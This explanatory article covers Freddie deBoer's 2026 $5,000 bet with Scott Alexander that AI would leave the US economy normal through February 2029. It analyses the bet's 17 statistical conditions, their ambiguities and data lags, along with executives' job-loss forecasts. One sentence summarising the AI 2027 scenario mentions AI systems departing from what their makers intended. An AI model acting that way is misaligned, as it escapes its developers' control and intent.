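# Freddie deBoer's 2026 offer to bet Scott Alexander that AI would leave the US economy normal

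## Who are Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander, and why did they argue about AI in early 2026?

In February 2026 the American writer Freddie deBoer publicly challenged the blogger Scott Alexander to a bet about artificial intelligence. DeBoer wagered $5,000 that the US economy would still look normal three years later. Alexander declined the three-year terms and offered the same bet for 2036. Neither man is an economist or an engineer, and the sum is small, but deBoer's offer set numerical terms for a dispute that both camps had mostly conducted without numbers.

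DeBoer is a former academic who writes a Substack newsletter, mainly about education, the media and politics. His doubts about AI concern large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and their makers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. DeBoer says he has doubted the grander claims for these systems since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet*, deBoer (2024) wrote that people who expect AI to abolish poverty and people who expect it to exterminate humanity both believe that ordinary life is about to stop. He thought the belief appealed to people because it promised that change, and he did not think a "moderately-clever chatbot" would bring it about. He had a smaller but still gloomy forecast, that the software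 that already picks people's next television series would also pick their purchases, and perhaps eventually spread into government and education.

The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, describes deBoer as staking out a position as an AI skeptic. A skeptic in this sense doubts that AI will soon transform the economy or human life, but may still find it useful. DeBoer told the technology show TBPN on 18 February that AI would matter and would eliminate some jobs but would not fundamentally remake human life, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

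Scott Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex, and has followed the debate about AI for well over a decade. He publicly joined it in April 2025 as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, at the risk of losing stock worth millions. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Alexander said that the group had asked him to help with the writing and that Kokotajlo's refusal was one reason he agreed. He said that so many people in AI have a financial stake in the excitement that it is hard to know whom to trust.

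*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how companies concentrate on AI that can write software, because AI research consists of writing software. Once the AI is good enough to help researchers, research speeds up and produces better AI, which speeds it up again. The scenario tracks this loop with a multiplier, the number of months of unaided progress that researchers make in one month with AI's help. Alexander recalled that the multiplier was about five in early 2027. In the scenario, general human-level AI arrives that year, and AI well beyond that level possibly in 2028. Heads of AI companies had been announcing such dates for some time, and the group wanted to show what the intervening steps might look like. Alexander told Patel that forecasts like this usually end in humiliation.

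DeBoer's post introduces Alexander as an AI enthusiast and a signatory of "the AGI 2027 thing". *AI 2027* is a scenario with authors, not a petition with signatories. DeBoer also gets its name wrong, as do Remmelt and Marcus, who call it "AGI 2027" on the forum LessWrong. "Enthusiast" fits badly too, since much of the scenario concerns an arms race with China and AI systems that depart from what their makers intended. For deBoer, though, whether someone hopes for or dreads AI is secondary, because both views assume an AI powerful enough to end the status quo. The two men had argued over a version of this question in 2024, and deBoer believed that Alexander had since grown irritated with him, only partly over AI.

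### The vocabulary of the dispute

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The term has no agreed definition. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but he published that in June, four months after the offer. DeBoer distrusted the term itself. In the passage that Kling quotes, he complains that it has no scientific definition and so lets people endlessly change what counts as AGI, which is why he wanted to bet on economic statistics.

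A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as probabilities by year. The middle estimate in the timeline Alexander gave in June, for example, was a 50% chance by 2034. Alexander pointed out to Patel that the forecasting site Metaculus had expected AGI around 2050 when asked in 2020, around 2040 a few years later, and around 2030 by the spring of 2025. He took this as evidence that informed people had underestimated the pace of AI progress, but granted that the latest estimate might also prove wrong.

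Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and jobs, and it can lag far behind what the technology can do. Software is one example. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. In January 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reported that this had largely come true inside Anthropic. At most other businesses AI was writing between 20% and 40% of code, although much the same tools were on the market.

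Much of the argument between deBoer and Alexander concerns the lag between AI's abilities and their effect on the economy. Someone can expect AGI very soon and still think the unemployment rate in 2029 will look unremarkable, because firms, regulators and customers take years to adapt. The more dramatic forecasts of February 2026 tended to conflate ability with effect, or their readers did.

### The forecasts in the air

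The loudest came from Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, the company behind the writing assistant HyperWrite. He posted an essay on X on Tuesday 10 February. By Thursday morning X's counter, which is not very reliable, showed 73 million views (QOSHE, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You*, 2026). Fortune ran a shortened version on the 11th, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which likens the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus and most were not. His evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished software that the AI has already opened, clicked through and corrected. He argues that workers in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other fields are about to experience what programmers just have, and he says the people building the systems expect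 this in one to five years. The newsletter post *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes a version in which he adds that he thinks less than that is more likely. The Fortune text refers more vaguely to more disruption soon.

Shumer's argument depends mostly on the step from programming to other work, and programming is a favorable case because an AI can run an app to find out whether it works. It has no such quick test for a legal opinion or a marketing plan. Shumer was also more careful about timing than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the *capability* for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026 but would need some time to spread through the economy, slowed by licensing, regulation and the need for physical presence. His claims therefore committed him to rather little about the economic statistics of early 2029. Chilson and Frazier (2026),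 in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accepted his point that AI could now complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and most of his conclusions irresponsible.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in a Financial Times interview, which Futurism says was published on Wednesday 11 February. Anthropic's new office agent, Claude Cowork, had already made people nervous about their jobs. Suleyman expected AI to reach human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks. He was talking about white-collar work done at a computer by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August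 2027.

Suleyman was talking about tasks, but Fortune (2026), reporting the interview on 13 February, made it a claim about jobs, with law and business graduates facing the prospect of being out of luck in 18 months. A job consists of many tasks, and a firm that automates most of them may dismiss the worker, or may keep the worker for the rest and sell more of the product. Suleyman's forecast could therefore come true on schedule and either leave employment much as it was or reduce it severely.

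Amodei's forecast is the one people most often misreport. According to TBPN Digest's summary of deBoer's interview, Amodei claimed "last week" that 50% of *all* jobs would disappear within a couple of years. The error, whether deBoer's or the summary's, is a large one. Amodei made the original forecast in May 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said AI could wipe out half of all *entry-level white-collar* jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. The job-loss forecast doesn't cover nurses, electricians or senior lawyers. Amodei repeated the entry-level figure in January 2026, in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" and on stage at Davos, and Shumer quoted it correctly in February.

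In the January essay, Amodei also expected AI to be as capable as all humans within two years. Kahn explains that Amodei still predicted the loss of only half of entry-level office jobs, over as long as five years, because the ability would take time to spread. On 12 February, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: 'We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious'*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei spoke of disruption over "low single digit numbers of years" and worried whether people could adapt fast enough.

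Amodei's forecast could prove entirely right and deBoer could still win the bet, which ends in February 2029. Five years from May 2025 is May 2030, and Amodei repeated the five-year span in January 2026, which taken literally extends his deadline to January 2031. Unemployment of 20%, the top of his range, would break the 18% ceiling in deBoer's terms, but the bottom of the range, 10%, is well below it.

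Amodei's emphasis also changed. In May 2026, three months after the offer, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can raise total demand for it. Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and that part will grow to fill their time and make them perhaps ten times as productive. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under such strain might behave strangely. By July, his framing had shifted considerably over the year, according to Fortune (2026).

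DeBoer's simpler objection to both executives was that each had a direct financial interest in making AI sound momentous. According to TBPN Digest, he is never sure how seriously such people take their own predictions. The suspicion is reasonable, and other observers shared a version of it. Kahn called Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, while adding that Amodei was not insincere. But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a forecast is wrong, and the objection applies poorly to Alexander, who does not sell AI. DeBoer was objecting to a general mood about AI, and Alexander was one of its more moderate representatives. He answered deBoer's challenge by saying that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s.

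### Why a bet

DeBoer chose Alexander partly because Alexander's readers take bets seriously. Many of them follow prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. DeBoer noted in his post that Alexander had long been interested in these markets, which are based on the idea that people predict better with money at stake. A bet also makes both sides write down what they expect to happen, by when, and who will decide the result, which columnists seldom do. Betting on disagreements has its critics. Professional traders find a refusal to bet suspicious, but it is not obvious that the same inference holds for people who do not trade for a living.

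People had already made several such bets about AI. Kokotajlo reminded Patel of one by the economist Robin Hanson, who had bet that AI revenue would stay low and had been too pessimistic. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for good or ill. Caplan expects it to work slowly, as electricity did, though he calls his own summary of their disagreement "vague poetry" compared with the literal wording of the bet. Remmelt and Marcus have bet on whether the AI market will crash. Remmelt gives himself about one chance in four of winning and Marcus gives him about 4%, so both can find the same odds favorable.

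DeBoer's offer belongs to this family, and traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened a market called *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* A companion Manifold market on the individual conditions, *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following*, quotes the title of his post, "I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years". The settlement date is 14 February 2029, which puts the start of the three years on Saturday 14 February 2026. DeBoer published the post on that day or within a few days of it, since he was defending the offer on TBPN by the following Wednesday.

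DeBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy by 14 February 2029, and he defined that with 17 measurable conditions. He would win if all 17 held on that date and lose if any failed.

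## What exactly did deBoer offer to bet?

DeBoer wanted the winner certified and paid the $5,000 on the settlement date, according to a passage of his post that a commenter copied into an Astral Codex Ten thread. Manifold's copy of the terms includes no odds, so the offer seems to be an even-money bet, in which each side risks the same sum. The terms also don't name a judge to certify the winner.

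DeBoer loses the bet if any of the 17 conditions is false, whatever the cause, and none of them mentions AI. If a war or a new pandemic pushed unemployment to 19% in February 2029, he would owe Alexander $5,000 even if no one had lost a job to AI. Kling noted that this rule works against deBoer.

### The 17 conditions

The table keeps deBoer's order and six groups. BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures employment, pay, productivity and consumer prices. "Real" means adjusted for inflation.

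| Group | No. | What must be true on 14 February 2029 | What the measure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor market | 1 | Unemployment is 18% or lower | Share of people working or looking for work who have no job |
| | 2 | Labor force participation at ages 25 to 54 is 68% or higher | Share of that age group who have a job or are looking for one |
| | 3 | No BLS occupational category has lost half or more of its jobs | Number of jobs in a group of similar occupations |
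| Growth and productivity | 4 | Real GDP is at most 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | Value of everything the country produces, after inflation |
| | 5 | Nonfarm labor productivity has grown by at most 8% in any one year and 20% over the three years | Output per hour of work outside farming |
| Prices and markets | 6 | The S&P 500 is at most 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level | Index of the share prices of about 500 large US companies |
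| | 7 | CPI inflation has averaged between -2% and 18% a year over three years | Yearly change in the price of what households typically buy |
| Corporate structure | 8 | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | Profit as a share of revenue at the middle company on Fortune's list of the 500 largest US companies by revenue |
| | 9 | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's market value | Concentration of the stock market in a few firms |
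| White-collar work | 10 | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35% | Jobs in a broad group of industries that includes law, consulting and computer services |
| | 11 | Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, added together, is down by at most 45% | Jobs in five white-collar occupations |
| | 12 | The median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations is down by at most 60% | Pay of the middle worker in programming, data and mathematics jobs |
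| | 13 | The college wage premium is 30% or higher | How much more the median worker with a bachelor's degree earns than the median worker with only a high school diploma |
| Inequality | 14 | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60 | Inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything) |
| | 15 | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | Income share of the highest-earning hundredth |
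| | 16 | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | Wealth share of the richest thousandth |
| | 17 | Median household income, relative to the mean, is down by at most 40% | The middle household's income compared with the average, which very high incomes pull up |

The four conditions on GDP, share prices, inflation and profit margins have both a floor and a ceiling, while the other 13 have a limit on one side only. For example, deBoer loses if too many white-collar jobs disappear or inequality rises too much, but not if AI creates so much work that the number of software developers doubles. He also doesn't lose if inequality falls sharply, unless it falls because the value of a college degree collapses.

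Several conditions in the white-collar group cover disruption that would largely not show up in the unemployment rate. Professional and business services employed roughly 22 million people in early 2026, in a labor force of about 170 million. A 35% fall would remove nearly eight million jobs. Even if all of those people stayed unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than five percentage points and remain far below 18%. However, the sector is an imprecise measure of office work, because BLS defines it by industry and includes temporary-employment agencies, security firms and cleaning contractors. Large job losses among lawyers and consultants could therefore coincide with steady employment among guards and janitors, which is a good reason to have condition 11 as well.

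### The limits as yearly rates

To reach the upper limit of 35% growth over three years, GDP would have to grow by about 10.5% a year, compounded (1.105 cubed is about 1.35). The US economy last sustained that pace during the Second World War. A 30% fall, the lower limit, would mean shrinking by about 11% a year. In the Great Depression, GDP fell by roughly a quarter over four years.

Productivity has the tighter limit. A rise of 20% over three years is about 6.3% a year, so productivity could stay under the 8% cap every year and still exceed the three-year cap. Three years of 7% growth, for example, come to 22.5%. TBPN Digest gives productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025 and an average of 1.4% over the past decade. Three more years like 2025 would add up to a little over 8%, less than half of what deBoer allows.

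GDP is roughly output per hour multiplied by hours worked. If productivity rose by 20%, the bet's limit, hours would have to rise by 12.5% for GDP to reach its ceiling, and hours do not normally grow nearly that fast. An AI boom would therefore almost certainly break the productivity condition first, which makes the GDP ceiling close to redundant. Productivity would also reach its limit if AI replaced workers and total hours fell by a sixth while total output stayed flat.

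The remaining limits also allow very fast change. A steady fall of about 26% a year would take the S&P 500 to its lower limit, and a steady rise of about 48% a year would take it to its upper limit. Inflation of 18% a year would raise prices by 64% over three years. Employment could shrink by 13% a year in professional and business services, and by 18% a year in deBoer's five white-collar occupations, before he lost on either.

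### Why economic statistics?

DeBoer distrusted the term AGI and also "the Singularity", a name for the point at which AI begins to improve itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. If two people bet on either, they may well disagree on the settlement date about whether it has happened. In the passage that Kling quotes, deBoer calls economic terms "more-or-less objective and measurable". Bettors can look up the unemployment rate, for example, without having to decide whether a system is intelligent.

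DeBoer's second reason was that if AI were about to revolutionize everything, the change would have to appear in large-scale economic data. He expected it to take the form of widespread job losses, exploding productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge work or extreme concentration of wealth. His conditions roughly put numbers on these effects. Some have both an upper and a lower limit because he also allowed for extreme change "in either direction". Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich and someone who expects it to wreck the economy could therefore both bet against him.

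The argument works well against people who expect the economy to change beyond recognition by 2029. It has less force against someone who expects AI to be very capable by then but slow to spread, because the statistics measure AI's economic effects, not its abilities.

### Why such wide limits?

Readers objected almost at once that the limits were too generous, and particularly that deBoer could never lose on an unemployment ceiling of 18%. He replied in a comment under Kling's post that he wanted limits extreme enough that crossing one would mean a real transformation, but not so extreme that nobody would bet against him. He had thought the forecasts' main prediction was that AI would soon put a great many people out of work, in which case 18% should not look absurd. He made the same argument on TBPN, where he said 18% was "not an extravagant figure" for anyone who really believed the forecasts.

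His other answer was that an unrelated catastrophe could lose him the bet. He wrote that unemployment had reached about 15% only five years earlier for a reason that had nothing to do with AI, and that he had found it difficult to set limits that avoided this risk. He was referring to April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. TBPN Digest wrongly attributes the 15% to the 2008 financial crisis, after which unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009.

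The worry about accidents is sound, because deBoer loses if a condition fails, whatever the cause. With an unemployment ceiling of, say, 9%, the offer would largely have been a bet on whether America would have a bad recession before 2029. But the pandemic is a weaker example than he suggests, because most of his conditions concern a single date, and unemployment was already below 7% by the end of 2020. A shock like that would have to arrive within months of February 2029 to hurt him. Unemployment could reach 25% in 2027 and he would still meet the first condition if it fell back to 18% by the settlement date. The productivity condition is an exception, since one year above 8% breaks it permanently.

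The floor for share prices fits the same concern about accidents, whether or not deBoer had a precedent in mind. He allowed for a fall of 60% in the S&P 500, which lost about 57% between its peak in October 2007 and its low in March 2009. A repeat of that crash, the worst since the Depression, would come close to his limit but would not lose him the bet.

DeBoer needed all 17 conditions to hold, so each one he added gave Alexander another way to win. Narrow limits would have made this a terrible bet for deBoer, so he had to set wide ones. He could have used fewer measures with tighter limits. He could also have exempted disasters unrelated to AI, but then someone would have had to decide what caused a recession, which economists can argue about for decades.

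The bet's conditions are so broad that they give "normal" an odd meaning. DeBoer was betting that the economy would avoid a list of extremes, so he could still win with unemployment at 17%, GDP down by a quarter and the stock market down by half. A Manifold commenter complained that the conditions were "broad enough to allow for hugely disruptive changes", and *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* also remarked on how much depended on the word "normal". The complaint is fair as a point about language, since an economy could meet every condition and still be in a dreadful state.

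### Where the wording is unclear

Some of deBoer's conditions could still lead to quarrels over definitions, though he chose statistics to avoid them. The vaguest term is "occupational category", which could mean a group of many millions of workers or a very small one, and his chances of winning depend heavily on which it means.

Condition 6 requires the S&P 500 to be "within -60% to +225%" of its February 2026 level. The natural reading is that both figures are changes, because an index can't stand at minus 60% of its old level. If the index stood at 100 in February 2026, it would have to be between 40 and 325 in February 2029, not between 40 and 225. DeBoer didn't say which February level he meant. The market was closed on the 14th, a Saturday, so he could have meant, for example, the close on Friday the 13th or the average for the month. The difference would matter only if the index finished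 very near a limit.

The wage condition confused people more. DeBoer wrote that the median wage for computer and mathematical occupations must be "not more than 60% lower" in real terms. One Manifold trader wondered whether wages had to fall by 40% for deBoer to win, but after reading the sentence three times, correctly concluded that wages must be at least 40% of their current level. If the median wage were $100,000 in February 2026, it could fall to $40,000 in February 2026 dollars and still meet the condition.

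In condition 11, deBoer wanted to count software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers "as defined by" BLS, but BLS has no occupation called consultant. The nearest is "management analysts", which covers management consultants but leaves out many other people who call themselves consultants. BLS also counts occupations in two ways. Its survey of employers excludes the self-employed, while its monthly survey of households includes them. Many writers are self-employed, so if AI dried up freelance work, the loss would show up in the household survey but mostly not in the employer survey. However, writers are a small part of the combined total and software developers are a very large part, so neither problem is likely to decide the bet.

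The condition on median and mean income limits how far the ratio between them may fall, rather than how far household income itself may fall. Suppose the median household's income is 70% of the mean. A 40% fall in that ratio would take it to 42%. This could happen even if the median household grew richer, as long as incomes at the top grew fast enough. In a slump that made everyone poorer together, the ratio might not fall that far. Reading the 40% as percentage points would put the limit at 30% of the mean, but deBoer's phrase, "fallen by more than 40%", suggests a proportional fall.

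Productivity growth above 8% in any individual year breaks the condition, but it is unclear whether deBoer meant calendar years, years that run from one February to the next, or any four consecutive quarters. Calendar years are the simplest choice. The quarterly figures in the news don't count, although BLS usually states them as annual rates. Productivity grows a little over 2% in a quarter reported "at an annual rate of 9%".

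### Which Gini coefficient?

DeBoer gives the Gini coefficient a limit of 0.60 but doesn't say what it should measure. He must have meant income, because most estimates put the Gini coefficient for American wealth above 0.8, already over his limit. But the government measures income distribution in more than one way.

The obvious candidate is the Census Bureau's annual figure, which news reports usually quote. The bureau's *Income in the United States* for 2024 bases its main estimates on money income before tax, excluding in-kind benefits, and puts after-tax estimates in an appendix. According to *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026), this measure includes wages, investment income and cash from government programs such as Social Security and unemployment insurance. It excludes food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance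 for people on low incomes.

The choice could matter in the kind of future the bet is about. AI might shift a large share of income from workers to company owners, and the government might respond by taxing the owners heavily and giving everyone else free health care. The main Census figure would exclude both the tax and the health care, so it would show far more inequality than households experienced. If the government sent people checks instead, the figure would include the checks but still exclude the tax that paid for them.

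The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, makes its own estimates of how personal income is distributed. In June 2026 it released figures for 2025 that Equitable Growth (2026), a research organization that studies inequality, called the most comprehensive federal measure of income inequality. DeBoer's terms don't exclude them. The other two inequality conditions have similar gaps. Economists' estimates of the top 1%'s income share differ by several percentage points, depending on how they treat taxes, benefits and income that never appears on a tax return. These gaps would affect the result only if inequality rose a long way toward deBoer's limits, because the two sides would then have reason to prefer different series.

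### Figures that will arrive after the settlement date

DeBoer wanted to certify the winner on 14 February 2029, but many of the necessary figures will not be available yet. The S&P 500 figure will be, since the 14th is a Wednesday and the market will be open. For unemployment, BLS asks households about the week containing the 12th of the month, so its February survey will cover the week of the 14th, but it normally publishes the result in early March. The latest rate available to the bettors on the 14th would be January's.

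The government reports GDP by quarter, so there is no official figure for February 2026 or February 2029. The practical comparison would be between the first quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2028, for which the government would normally publish a first estimate in late January 2029. That covers 11 quarters of growth instead of 12, which helps deBoer slightly because GDP has less time to reach either limit.

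The annual statistics lag much further behind. *Income in the United States* (2026), which gives income and inequality estimates for 2025, came out on 15 September 2026, as scheduled (Census Bureau, 2026). On the same calendar, the estimates for 2028 will appear around September 2029, seven months after the settlement date, so in February 2029 the Census Bureau's newest Gini coefficient and median and mean household incomes will describe 2027. Fortune normally publishes its list around June, using accounts from the previous financial year, so the newest median profit margin will also mostly describe 2027.

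BLS's employer survey of occupations, the usual source for wages in computer and mathematical jobs, has a similar delay. Each set of estimates describes the month of May, comes out about a year later, and pools responses from about three years. If programmers' pay collapsed in the second half of 2028, the estimates available in February 2029 would not include the collapse, and neither would the next set, for May 2028. It would first appear in the estimates for May 2029, diluted with data from better years.

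These delays favor deBoer if disruption comes late in the bet, when people who expect AI to speed up its own progress would expect most of it. If AI began replacing office workers on a large scale in the summer of 2028, the monthly jobs figures would show it in time, but the Census estimates would not show the effect on inequality until after deBoer had been paid. The two men could have agreed to wait until September 2029 to judge the slow measures. A strict reader might even insist on the figures for 2029 itself, which are due around September 2030. But deBoer's instruction to certify and pay on the day suggests using the latest published figures, which makes the three-year bet closer to a two-year one for several of his 17 conditions.

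## Why did deBoer think skepticism deserved to be taken seriously?

DeBoer had been attacking the grander forecasts about AI for well over a year before he offered to bet against them. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the opening of his post about the bet, where he writes that several kinds of "AI psychosis" are going around and that the biggest is that everyone has lost their minds about AI. He had several arguments for his skepticism, and they vary in quality. The better ones support a three-year bet on a normal economy more strongly than they support his wider view that AI is an ordinary technology.

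### Who gets a hearing

In *No, I Mean It*, deBoer complained that the mainstream media had almost entirely left out AI skeptics. By skeptics he meant people who thought AI's effects would be much smaller than advertised, not "doomers", who expect it to be catastrophic. He said that the podcasters Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson regularly discussed AI without inviting any skeptics. He gave some credit to Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, hosts of the technology podcast Hard Fork, for interviewing the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor.

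DeBoer thought that journalists and academics were afraid of looking foolish, and that predicting a revolution was safer because, if it didn't arrive, they could always say "Wait until next year!" (He later accused Alexander of a similar retreat.) The heads of AI companies also gain financially from dramatic forecasts. DeBoer didn't allege a conspiracy, but he thought both the people making the claims and the people reporting them were inclined to predict dramatic change.

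DeBoer's complaint has some truth in it, but he overstated it. He wrote in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that a special AI issue of the New York Times Magazine contained "not a single line of real skepticism". A commenter on the discussion forum The Motte, in the thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025*, pointed out that the issue's first headline was a question about whether it was bad that everyone was using AI for everything. One contributor to the issue compared chatbots to a brilliant assistant who is high on ketamine about 30% of the time.

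Prominent skeptics could publish their views. In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, the economist DeLong (2025) wrote that he had seen nothing from language models that would make them more important than the spreadsheet. He was answering the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who, by DeLong's account, treated an effect on the scale of the microprocessor as the low estimate. If even cautious estimates were that high, deBoer had reason to think the discussion was lopsided.

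He also thought skeptics attracted an odd amount of anger. When his offer came up on Astral Codex Ten, one reader agreed that people enjoyed beating up on a fairly small number of skeptics. Another reader then called Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, "just an embarrassment", but added that they had once been a vocal skeptic and had changed their mind because of new evidence.

Alexander could be scornful too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published in October 2026, he told the psychologist that his public writing on AI had been dishonorable, and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California bans duels (Alexander, 2026). Still, Alexander had challenged Pinker, a skeptic, to a public debate and then promised to answer him in writing, which is more or less what deBoer wanted podcasters to do.

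DeBoer's argument was weaker when he explained why his opponents believed what they did. He traced the excitement about AI to unhappiness with modern life and to people's natural tendency to think their own time is special. He wrote that Alexander and the others really wanted to be free of pointless meetings, student loans, disease and death.

The post that opened the discussion on The Motte called this Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. Its author gave the example of someone who says they have €2,000 in the bank. A theory about why they might be embarrassed by their spending won't reveal the balance, so someone has to check the account. The author agreed with deBoer that much of the hype was unwarranted and credited him with real factual arguments. The author also thought he was probably right about the wishful thinking, but that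 it had no bearing on whether the predictions would come true.

DeBoer's guess about the political scientist Yascha Mounk shows how easy it is to misjudge someone's motives. Mounk had criticized the essayist Jia Tolentino for dismissing AI, and deBoer suspected that Mounk was angry because he used language models for most of his own writing and felt judged. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk did not use them that way.

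A forecaster's motives matter when readers have to take the forecast on trust. If a chief executive says that unreleased models will soon replace office workers, outsiders can't inspect the models, so it is sensible to ask what the executive gains from the claim. That question is less useful for *AI 2027*, which lays out its reasoning for anyone to criticize. DeBoer's own motives can also be questioned. Kling thought he was "one of the people who just hates the technology", and The Argument, a magazine, warned that people who hate AI are prone to conclude that it won't matter economically.

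### The internet and the smartphone

DeBoer's main historical argument was that technologies can change daily life without changing how fast the economy grows. According to TBPN Digest, he said that the internet and the smartphone had profoundly reshaped culture and society, yet productivity and GDP were growing at nearly the same rates as in the mid-1990s, before either took hold.

The two ends of that comparison roughly match. BLS figures show that productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and TBPN Digest gives 1.4% for the past decade. But the comparison skips the years from about 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew twice as fast, at around 3% a year. GDP grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000, compared with a little over 2% in the 2010s.

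When growth speeds up temporarily, the economy keeps what it gained after growth slows again. Nine years of 3% growth raise output per hour by about 30%, while nine years of 1.5% growth raise it by about 14%. By the end of the boom, an hour of work therefore produced roughly 14% more than it would have at the old pace. DeBoer's comparison would not capture any of this lasting gain, however large it was.

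Economists attribute much of the boom to information technology, including cheaper computers and the way retailers and wholesalers reorganized around them. The internet was only part of this. The smartphone fits deBoer's argument much better, since the iPhone came out in 2007 and productivity growth was slow for more than a decade afterwards. The statistics miss some of its benefits, though, because free maps, searches and video calls add very little to measured output.

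DeBoer also pointed to the Human Genome Project. According to TBPN Digest, a distinguished geneticist assured his class at school in 1998 that the project would make doctors obsolete within a decade. Another example he liked to cite was nuclear power, which people in the mid-20th century could reasonably have expected to supply most of the world's energy. More systematic evidence also supports skepticism. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu says he reviewed futurists' past predictions in 2022 and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. But Luu has repeatedly said that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take, so he doesn't treat the futurists' record as a reason to dismiss AI.

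Some of the disappointments look less disappointing over a longer period. A scientist who replied to deBoer said that gene sequencing was steadily transforming medicine, but slowly, because biology is complicated and expensive to study. The scientist thought the technology industry's mistake was to insist everything would change tomorrow.

DeBoer's examples of technologies that transformed life raise the same problem of timing. He wrote that the car had utterly changed the American landscape within 25 years of becoming a mass consumer product, and that anyone on a hill at night could see what electricity had done to the town below. ChatGPT was less than three years old when he made this comparison, and three years after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, someone looking out of a window would still have seen more horses than cars.

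DeBoer also challenged AI's admirers to go a month without language models, then a month without indoor plumbing, and report which was harder. The challenge is a funny rebuttal to the claim that AI matters more than fire, but it only measures how much people depend on a technology today. In 1900, when few American homes had electricity, most families would have found a month without it easy.

One reader had lived without plumbing as a child in rural China, where the household took turns shoveling out a brick privy. The reader disagreed with deBoer about whether it would be worse to lose plumbing or information technology. They wrote that without plumbing they would be much the same person with more chores, but without information technology they would not have the thoughts and principles they considered their own.

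The slow spread of earlier technologies is nevertheless a good reason to bet on a normal economy in early 2029. Three years at the 3% pace of the computer boom would raise productivity by a little over 9%, less than half of what deBoer's terms allow, so even the biggest economic effect that anyone can plausibly credit to the internet would have counted as normal.

The Argument also criticized people who like technology and therefore assume that AI will make everyone richer smoothly, as the internet did. That comparison is a weaker reason to expect AI to stay ordinary. The internet moved information around and left people to do most of the thinking. If AI can do the thinking as well, companies can copy it and put it to work in a way they never could with the internet, and we can infer little from the productivity record of the 1990s about what would follow.

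### The temporal Copernican principle

DeBoer's most ambitious argument applies to any forecast of an imminent turning point in history, whatever the technology. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer asked commentators to assume the same about their place in time. He wrote it in 2024 about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but he included Alexander in a long list of people he thought had made the same mistake.

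DeBoer reasoned that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and might last another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover about 0.033% of those 300,000 years. If the most important period in human history were equally likely to fall at any time, it would be very unlikely to fall within his life. DeBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%, which is ten times too high and made his case look weaker than it was.

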